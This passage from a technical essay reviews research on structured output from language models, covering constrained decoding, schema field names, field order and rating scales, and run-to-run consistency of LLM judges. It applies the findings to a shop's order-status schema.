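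An "unknown" option can also lead a model to abstain on questions it could have answered correctly. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested three models on whether conclusions followed from stated facts, using only questions whose answer was true or false. With "Unknown" added as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the extra choice made little difference.

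However, the models tended to choose "Unknown" on questions that were harder for them. When they had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got about 66% right, compared with 79% on the full set and 50% for guessing. A calculation from the study's averages puts their accuracy at about 91% on the questions they did answer when "Unknown" was available.

That is a good trade-off for the shop, because an unnecessary `unclear` means one more look at the order database, while a wrong `complete` leaves a customer without a lamp. The developer also needs to define what an empty field means, because a form that treats null and missing fields alike cannot show whether there was no evidence or the model skipped the question. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, separates the two. If the answer key has null and the model gives a value, it counts as a hallucination. If the key has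 a value and the model leaves the field out, it counts as an omission.

### The dispute over the format tax

The missing option makes a right answer impossible. A separate question is whether a format lowers accuracy when the right answer is available. Lee and colleagues call this loss the format tax:

Format tax = accuracy when answering freely − accuracy when answering in the format

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse under format restrictions such as JSON and XML. In November 2024, Kurt disputed the evaluations behind that conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding and so had a commercial interest in the answer. An outside review, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), still found the rebuttal compelling. It summarises the objections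 as poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a model to extract the answers. The review also maintained, as its title suggests, that structured output can reduce performance.

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave models mathematics, science and logic questions under three conditions: no format, a prompt asking for a format, and the same prompt with constrained decoding. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it with the prompt alone.

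Merely asking for a structured answer can lower accuracy, and their data suggest this is because the model writes out less of its working and so has less to base its final answer on. About 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free ones, typically by well over a hundred tokens. Models were most likely to go from a correct answer to a wrong one where the length had changed most.

Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost no accuracy on average when asked to answer in a particular format, and sometimes gained. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. But when the decoder forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer mathematics questions in XML, an unfamiliar format, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholder text about solving the problem instead of solving it. Enforced JSON caused no such loss.

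Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite pattern with 200 grade-school mathematics problems:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly at most, and raised it for two of the models. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.4 for gpt-oss (a noisier result) and 25.3 for Llama. Such comparisons can easily go wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen scored only 27.2% when answering freely, because a setting that made it reason at length was still on and it ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

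Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained decoding on eleven open models, using the same prompt and expected format for both. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names. The researchers kept the reasoning text fixed and changed only how a second step extracted the answer. Requiring exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% on Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning and from 86.8% to 89.9% on Qwen3.5-9B's. Models still often did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely, but the researchers attribute this gap to differences in prompts and output formats.

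### What reconciles the results

The theorem covers the choice of a final answer after the reasoning is finished, whereas Verma enforced the format while the model was still solving the problem. If a model would normally work through a sum before opening the JSON object, a mask that applies from the first token prevents that. This could explain Llama's large loss of accuracy, although Verma's comparison does not isolate the cause.

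Results for the same Llama model on other tasks fit this explanation. When Verma tested whether it called the right software function with the right arguments, it already produced valid calls without enforcement, and enforcement changed its accuracy by 0.0 points. On Li's restaurant orders, enforcement lowered its accuracy on the `status` field from 74.3% to 69.7%. The same model therefore lost 25 points, 5 points or nothing, depending on what the format interrupted. Qwen3-8B's results also varied, with a JSON request raising its accuracy by 4.2 points on Verma's problems but lowering it by about 9 on the harder competition mathematics that Lee and colleagues used.

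Scoring explains another part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from malformed replies, so a correct answer in broken JSON could still count. Nguyen and colleagues counted such answers as wrong, which gives constrained decoding credit for repairing the format. Nguyen's method is closer to the shop's situation if its software discards whatever it can't parse, while Lee's is closer if the software retries.

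*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that is still hard to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, was asked to fill in calendar bookings. With a prompt alone, all of its objects fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, all still fitted but only 48.0% were correct, mostly because of wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking. A mask that allowed the valid objects the model was already writing should have changed almost nothing, so the enforced setup must have differed in some other way, perhaps by ruling out the model's usual spacing or field order, which a schema check ignores. In the same study, another small model's accuracy under enforcement depended on which serving software ran it. Developers therefore need to test the combination of model, schema and software that they will use.

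Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and extraction tasks, so applying it to self-labels is an inference. A label such as `user_state` may need less written reasoning than a mathematics problem, in which case the loss of accuracy should be smaller. Li's `status` field is the closest evidence, because it records a judgement about the customer's request. Enforcing the schema changed accuracy on that field by 1 point or less in three of the four models, while Llama lost more. But each judgement concerned a single customer message, and a long conversation with many tool results may require more reasoning.

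### Valid forms with wrong values

Enforcing a schema guarantees only the form of the output, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. On the Structured Output Benchmark of Singh and colleagues, all 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right overall. The best model filled in every field correctly in only about half of its forms. In a typical mistake, a model gave a product's target age range as 25 to 35 when the people in the meeting had said 15 to 35.

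Enforcing the schema barely changed accuracy when Singh and colleagues tested it on three models reading meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 passed the JSON check less often with enforcement on than with it off.

Enforcing a schema can fix formatting errors but still allow missing or meaningless content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Enforcement made every output valid, up from as little as 78.6%, and accuracy generally rose. On a receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, but got every value right once the decoder required numbers. Another task required a web search and then an email. The smallest model left out the email with or without enforcement, because the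 schema required only one action. Another model included the email, but its body was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Enforcement can also hide errors. In Ray's main experiment, on three very small models, enforcement raised the share of outputs that were valid from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were valid but wrong also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%. The models did poorly on these tasks either way, but a program can catch broken JSON and try again, while a well-formed wrong answer passes the same check. A developer who tracked only parsing failures would have seen this change as an improvement.

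### Reasoning first and formatting second

If the format lowers accuracy by interrupting the reasoning, the remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. In the two-pass version, the shop's software first prompts the model to explain in prose whether the replacement order has gone through and what in the context supports that. A second call, with constrained decoding on, uses that explanation to fill in the form. The mask then acts on a conclusion the model has already written down, which is close to the situation the theorem describes.

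Lee and colleagues compared a two-call method with single-pass formatting in 72 combinations of model, task and format. The two-call method raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, with significant improvements in 42 combinations and significant losses in 2. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay.

The alternative is to turn on the model's thinking mode, so that it reasons in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but made 11 of the 72 combinations significantly worse. Two-pass formatting is therefore safer for a model the developer has not tested. The recent closed models lost little or no accuracy to formatting, so for them the second call may only add expense.

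A third method needs only one call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then switches on the constraint. In their later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens to an answer. A developer can also put a reasoning field in the schema before the label.

Ray tested a similar "reason free, constrain late" approach on four small models. With this approach, 40.7% of answers were correct and usable, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. Ray also reports that late formatting preserved the 91.5% accuracy on calendar bookings, but this is weak evidence because a program had repackaged the answers from the prompt-only test, so their accuracy could not have changed.

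A model can reason correctly and still choose the wrong label. Ling and colleagues used a separate model to read the reasoning behind the needless "Unknown" answers, and in 40.6% of cases it judged that the reasoning had reached the correct label. Software can check for such mismatches by comparing the explanation with the completed form. The schema for the second pass also still needs the `unclear` label. Without it, the form will come back as `complete`, `in_progress` or `blocked` even if the explanation says that the tool's reply doesn't show whether the order went through.

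## Field names, descriptions and field order

When constrained decoding reaches a field name, the mask usually allows only one continuation, so the name appears regardless of what the model would have written. The name then becomes part of the context for the value that follows. The probability of a value v is P(v | context, field name), so a different name can change it. Field descriptions come earlier, in the text that explains the format. A schema therefore also serves as a set of instructions, even if the developer wrote it only to make the output easy to parse.

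### One field with two names

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) measured the effect of a field name by changing only its wording. Seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and returned a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. Le named the reasoning field either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

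The name occurs in two places, the copy of the schema in the prompt and the schema that the decoder enforces, so there are four ways to place the long version. These are the results for four of the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems:

| Model | Short name in both | Long name in prompt only | Long name in enforced schema only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27% | 84.15% | 89.08% | 88.10% |
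| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57% | 88.93% | 89.76% | 91.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38% | 77.03% | 69.83% | 76.72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50% | 63.46% | 48.45% | 68.46% |

Changing only the enforced field name raised accuracy for five of the seven models and lowered it for two. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 8 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 12.

The two placements also affect each other. Le measures this with an interaction term, where R is accuracy:

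Δ_int = R_both − R_prompt − R_enforced + R_neither

The interaction is the difference between the accuracy with both changes and the accuracy predicted by adding their separate effects. For Llama-3.2-3B, the prompt change alone added 2.96 points and the enforced name alone removed 12.05, giving a predicted accuracy of 51.41%. The actual accuracy was 68.46%, so the interaction was about +17 points. For Qwen2.5-7B it was −3.9 points, because the second instruction added nothing to the first.

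A mismatch between field names, rather than the long name itself, may explain most of Llama's loss. In that condition the field is called `steps` in the prompt, but the decoder forces the long name. Llama improved when the long name appeared in both places. Developers who generate the prompt and the decoder's constraints from one schema never create this mismatch, so the useful comparison for them is between the first and last columns. There, the long name raised the scores of six of the seven models by 3 to 14 points and lowered the seventh's by 2.

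Le also derives a condition under which a better name stays better after masking. Let R_P(k) be the expected accuracy with name k before masking, and D(k) the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far masking changes the probabilities of the field's possible values. Masking can move the accuracy by at most B(k) = √(D(k)/2), so the long name keeps an advantage whenever:

R_P(long) − R_P(short) > B(long) + B(short)

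If the long name raises accuracy by 8 points without masking, and masking can shift accuracy with or without the long name by at most 3 points, the long name still has an advantage of at least 2 points under masking. Le did not measure D(k), so the condition shows how a benefit could disappear but does not explain any particular result.

The evidence is weaker on the harder problems of Math500. Enforcing the name clearly affected only two models there, and both did worse, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B falling from 41.8% to 24.0%. On GSM8K, the same model's gain of 6.4 points became a loss of 13.4 when Le raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8. All seven models are small and now old, and Le tried only one alternative wording, and only on mathematics. The experiment is a good reason to test field names, but it doesn't show how to choose one.

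### Where to put the definitions

A developer can define "complete" in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, or in the field's `description`. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, compared the two by having models sort 48 short workplace messages by argument structure, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The four labels were invented words, including "tomil" and "varek", so models could not guess the categories from their names. Without definitions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

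Lin tested ten configurations of six models, running each condition five times. The table gives the results with extended reasoning turned off. For the third column of results, Lin kept the system prompt correct but gave each label in the schema another label's definition.

| Model | Definitions in schema | Definitions in system prompt | Correct prompt, wrong schema | Definitions in schema, plus reasoning field |
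|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 93.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 7.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 83.8% | 65.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | not reported |

Moving the definitions from the schema to the system prompt raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 by 11 to 13 points and made almost no difference to the other models. Lin attributes the gap to location, but a control condition suggests that formatting explains part of it. When Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but wrapped them in JSON, GPT-5.4 fell to 78.8%, slightly below its score with the definitions in the schema. GPT-4.1 fell to 82.9%, losing about half of its gain. These two models may handle definitions better in prose than in JSON.

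The conflict test gave larger effects. A model that always followed the schema's swapped definitions would score zero, so Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 7.1%, far below chance, means it mostly followed the schema over the prompt. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% with the definitions in either place, so a developer who tested only consistent instructions would have missed the problem. Medium reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's score under conflict only to 75.8%. The older GPT-5.4 was unaffected, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

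A complete swap is the worst case, and an outdated description should do less damage. The test set is also small. Each message is worth 2.1 points, so the placement gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is only five or six messages, while Haiku's drop under conflict is about 22. Lin's additional experiments with several fields found no reliable placement effect in either direction. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place, by default the system prompt.

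### Reason first or label first

The last column of the table shows the effect of a required free-text reasoning field placed before the label. Adding this field raised accuracy by about 15 to 24 points in every configuration that had room to improve, more than moving the definitions did. Extended reasoning alone had not helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, but adding the field with extended reasoning on raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 99.2%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% with medium reasoning and no extra field. Hidden reasoning can therefore make the field unnecessary, but developers can't assume that it will.

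Field order matters because the model writes from left to right. If the label comes first, the model has to choose it before writing the reasoning that might have changed it. In *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B got only about 23% of GSM8K right when it had to answer before reasoning. LLaDA, a diffusion model, refines all positions in parallel, so it can work out the reasoning before an answer that appears above it. It scored about 55% in either order. Function calling can have the same effect as a badly ordered schema. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned freely, but 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it then wrote only the function's arguments and no reasoning.

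Both of those models are old, and both tests used mathematics. For simple judgements, field order can matter less, or the opposite order can work better. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-32B to score short texts from 0 to 2 and found closer agreement with human annotators when the score came before the explanation. Dropping the explanation also reduced token use from about 150 per judgement to 10.

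A reason placed after the label can't improve that label. Suppose the shop's model has written `"task_status": "complete"` and the next field is `reason`. The model will most likely justify "complete", for example by writing "the agent created a replacement and informed the customer". Even if it writes instead that the order is still a draft, the label stays "complete".

A reason placed after the label can still influence the fields that follow it, and a developer can read it when the label turns out to be wrong. Software can also check it against the label, as with the explanation in two-pass formatting. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, an older model that reads images, chose the right answer in both orders, but its explanations partly failed to match the answer. Without fine-tuning, putting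 the explanation first made the answers harder to parse, a problem that separate schema fields avoid.

### Yes or no, five points or a hundred

A field's scale affects the answers too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. For GPT-5.2, 94.2% of the ratings were multiples of five, so moving the shop's cut-off from 0.91 to 0.94 would have almost no effect.

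They then varied the range. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, compares how well the model's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with how well they could, given its accuracy. A value of 1 means the two are equal.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

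The 0–20 scale gave the best results for every model, though its lead over 0–100 was small for GPT-5.2. Raising the minimum rating did more harm. On a 60–100 scale, GPT-5.2's result fell to 0.69 because the models still clustered their ratings near the top instead of spreading them across the range.

Scores for quality follow a different pattern. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models, including the older GPT-4o, rate the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. But the best scale was 0–10 for open-ended chatbot answers and 0–100 for sentence similarity. The study allowed fractional scores on every scale, so it tested the numerical range, not the number of available answers.

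Neither experiment included a yes/no question. The nearest evidence comes from *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models on scales with 2, 3, 5 and 9 options and measured how strongly a model's choice depended on an option's place in the list. For five of the six models, this bias was lowest with three or five options. Two-option questions were often among the worst, so a yes/no field is not necessarily the safe choice.

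### The order of options and the number of fields

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of position by rotating the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in every position. On a five-point scale, a model with no bias would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, picking the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, so no single order suits all models. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

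Telling the models to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging the scores over differently ordered lists also brought them closer to human ratings, and three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did. Asking ten times with the same order gave only 8%, because the bias was the same each time. None of these studies tested a list of statuses such as `complete` and `in_progress`, although those options also appear in some order.

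The shop's form asks for four judgements at once, and the questions can affect each other's answers. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge medical conversations against up to ten yes/no criteria, either together or one at a time. The two methods agreed on 88.7% of individual verdicts, but they agreed on every verdict for only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain the difference. With only three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, the two methods agreed on 70.1% of scores. In Xu and colleagues' tests, moving a criterion to another place in the list also shifted its average score, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

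None of this shows that separate questions give more accurate answers. The interference study uses the one-at-a-time verdicts as its standard because they are stable, but a stable verdict can be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three recent language models with cheaper classifiers in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, and reached the same overall conclusions whether the language models judged criteria together or separately. They also note that cost grows much more slowly than the number of requests, so a shop can afford a separate request for the one field that closes tickets.

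### Formatting since 2024

Concern about small changes in wording and layout comes largely from Sclar and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that varying spacing, separators and capitalisation could change accuracy by up to 76 points. That figure is for LLaMA-2-13B with a few examples in its prompt, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, and is a poor guide to current models.

Later work finds smaller effects that still vary by model. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) changed the prompt format of multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy varied by 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.6 for the 32B version, but in the Gemma 3 family the larger model varied more, by 5.9 points compared with 3.9. Models in the GPT-5.2 family were also sensitive to format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 outputs from four models and traced much of the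 difference in accuracy to replies that a program could not parse. Schema enforcement prevents most of these parsing failures, but it does not correct a misleading name or description.

### Rewriting `task_status`

Suppose the shop's system prompt says that a task is complete when the replacement order has been submitted, while the schema still contains an older definition:

```json
{
  "task_status": {
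    "type": "string",
    "description": "Complete once the customer has been informed.",
    "enum": ["complete", "in_progress", "blocked"]
  },
  "reason": { "type": "string" }
}
```

For the lamp order, the two definitions give opposite answers, because the agent has informed the customer but the order is still a draft. A better version is:

```json
{
  "what_the_order_record_shows": { "type": "string" },
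  "task_status": {
    "type": "string",
    "enum": ["complete", "in_progress", "blocked", "unclear"]
  }
}
```

The system prompt now defines all four labels in prose, and the old description has been removed. Lin's conflict test supports having a single definition, since a wrong description lowered GPT-5.5's score by 27 points even though the system prompt was correct. For every model in that test, the system prompt also worked at least as well as the schema, to within about a point.

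The reason is now a required field and comes before the label. This change produced the gains of 15 to 24 points. When the context contains `order_state: "draft"`, the model can write that the order is a draft before it chooses a status.

Its new name describes what the model should look at, and appears in both the prompt and the enforced schema. Le's results support using an instructive name in both places, but they come from small models doing mathematics, so this is the least certain of the changes. Unlike `proof_of_completion`, the new name also doesn't suggest an answer. `task_status` keeps its name because no experiment here shows that renaming a label field helps.

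The added `unclear` option gives the model a correct answer when the tool's reply is vague, which the results on omitted options show it needs. The sequence of the four labels is still arbitrary. The shop can test its effect by reversing the list on a sample of tickets where it already knows the state of the customer's order. If the model's answers change, the shop can ask with the labels in three different sequences and take the majority answer. Lin estimates that testing one model with both consistent and conflicting definitions takes fewer than 100 calls, so the shop can repeat the check whenever it changes models.

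## Agreement between repeated runs

A model can return `complete` on one run of a form and `in_progress` on the next, even when the context is identical. Reversing the list of labels is therefore a useful test only if the answers would have stayed the same without the reversal.

### Why an unchanged question gets different answers

Much of the variation between runs comes from deliberate random sampling. At temperature 1, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If `complete` has a probability of 0.6 and `in_progress` has 0.4, about four runs in ten return `in_progress`. At any other temperature T above 0, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

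Most hosted models don't give repeatable output even at temperature 0, though in theory they should. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by an AI company, explains why. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model computes many long sums of this kind for every token.

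In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company's researchers name the varying load on the server as the primary reason the order varies. A common theory had been that it varies because parts of a chip work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Load matters because a provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software splits its sums into blocks, and therefore the order in which it adds and rounds. The shop's form can therefore get slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight, depending on how many other customers' requests are in the batch.

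The remedy is to split the sums the same way at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released code that does this, and LMSYS built on it for SGLang, a program for running models. Developers who run an open model themselves can use the code, while those who call a hosted model depend on the provider.

At temperature 0, a rounding difference changes the output only where the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. This can happen at few points in a bare label because it is so short. If the model reasons first, it may write hundreds of tokens, and once one of them changes, the model generates the rest of its reasoning from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, GPU count and GPU version can all change a model's answers at temperature 0, especially in reasoning models.

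### Flip rate, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The flip rate is the share of runs that do not give an item's most common answer:

flip rate = 1 − n_max / N

N is the number of runs, and n_max is how many of them gave the most common answer. A model that returns `in_progress` three times and `complete` once has a flip rate of 25%. The chance that two runs disagree is a different quantity. If a model gives the less common of two answers a quarter of the time, two new runs differ with a probability of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%. Researchers report both quantities, and the chance of disagreement is always at least as large as the flip rate.

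Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa does, and it applies to two runs of one model just as it does to a model and a human. Suppose each run labels 90 of 100 tickets `complete` and the runs agree on 86 tickets. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. Each run labels ten tickets unfinished, but only three tickets get that label in both runs.

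The usual measure of agreement for numerical scores, such as frustration ratings from 0 to 10, is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between items rather than noise. It is calculated from the between-item mean square, MS_B, which measures how far apart the items' average scores are, and the residual mean square, MS_R, which measures the variation left after subtracting the effects of each item and each run. MS_R estimates the noise variance of a single score. MS_B estimates that noise variance plus k times the variance between items, where k is the number of runs.

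Suppose the shop scores a set of tickets four times and finds that MS_B is 2.0 and MS_R is 0.5. The variance between tickets is (2.0 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.375, and the noise variance is 0.5. For a single run:

ICC(3,1) = (MS_B − MS_R) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_R) = 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.43

This equals 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5). Averaging four runs divides the noise variance by four, to 0.125, so the reliability of the average is higher:

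ICC(3,4) = (MS_B − MS_R) / MS_B = 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75

Some papers give a formula for ICC(3,1) that is actually the one-way formula, ICC(1,1), because it uses the within-item mean square in place of MS_R. ICC(1,1) treats a shift in a whole run, such as every score rising by a point, as noise, whereas ICC(3,1) ignores the shift. The two give similar results when the runs differ only by chance, but they can differ a lot if the provider updates the model between runs. ICC(2,1) also counts such shifts as disagreement but estimates them separately.

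### How often verdicts change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. They made each choice 50 times at temperature 1, and 10 times at temperature 0. They also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the ICCs in the last column are calculated from these scores.

| Judge | Flip rate, temperature 1 | Flip rate, temperature 0 | ICC(2,1) of scores, temperature 1 |
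|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% | 0.77 |

Agreement differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. At temperature 1, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on ten questions, but on another question its most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs (it could also call a tie). The ICCs are low partly because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so scores varied little between items.

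Yagubyan attributes the flips at temperature 0 to the servers. But Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, which may account for some of the flips. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% with no randomness in its output, and one question reached 50% at temperature 0.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) avoided this problem by presenting each pair of answers in both orders every time and averaging the two verdicts. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Yorke used temperature 0 and a fixed model version, and completed all the runs on one day in October 2026.

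| Instructions to the judge | Average score (0–100) | Outcomes that changed on a rerun | Outcomes that differed from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with reasoning first | 53.5 | 21.2% | – |
| Accuracy given priority, with reasoning first | 53.0 | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Verdict label only | 49.4 | 5.6% | 41.6% |

Rerunning the default setup changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. The 21.2% is the chance that two runs disagree on a prompt, so it is not directly comparable with Yagubyan's flip rates.

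The outcome changed most often on prompts with narrow margins. It changed 43.4% of the time on prompts that were tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% on those with the widest margins in that run.

Asking for the label alone changed far more outcomes than a rerun did, but the label-only verdicts were much more repeatable. This fits the rounding explanation, since a short reply has fewer places to diverge. Being more repeatable does not make those verdicts better, because a judge can be very consistent by calling a tie whenever it hasn't worked out which answer is better. The label-only instructions also dropped the steps of writing a reference answer and checking for errors, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

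Putting a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy in Lin's tests, but it may also make the label less repeatable. The shop should still keep the field, because more accurate labels are worth some extra variation.

Some newer models are more repeatable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models score 15 Thai bar-exam answers at temperature 0 and return each score with a justification as JSON. They repeated this with three seeds (the numbers that initialise random choices) and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles several runs and numerical scores. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. With so few answers, the ranking of the models is uncertain, but Gemini and GPT clearly still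 varied at temperature 0.

Repeatability also depends on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the same work repeatedly at temperature 0. On school and textbook physics questions, 89–93% of answers received the same mark in all five runs. Of 60 scripts containing five short essays each, none received the same total in all six runs, and some totals varied by as much as 15 marks out of 100.

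### Why averaging does not remove bias

Repeating a question reduces only the errors that vary between runs. Taking a majority vote makes the model's more likely answer win more often, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the lamp order is still a draft, so the correct answer is `in_progress`, but the model returns `complete` with a probability of 0.6 and `in_progress` with 0.4. One run is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote is right only 35% of the time with three runs and 32% with five. If the probabilities were reversed, voting would raise accuracy from 60% to 65% with three runs and 68% with five.

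The same is true of averaged scores:

expected squared error = bias² + noise variance / k

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured both terms in a study with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, at temperature 0.7. Nine models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two.

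But the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 points below them. The noise variance averaged 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. For a model that is 100 points too harsh, the formula gives a typical error of 109 points with one run and 102 with four. No number of runs can bring the error below 100 because, as Sunkavalli points out, repeating runs makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

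Comparing the scores with human marks helped more. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to correct each model's average harshness, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 to 160 points. With only ten essays, it fell to 167. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays, which a uniform correction can't fix. The human marks came from practice-essay websites and also contain errors. But on four sets of English essays with two trained markers each, the best model's error was smaller than the gap between the markers on only one.

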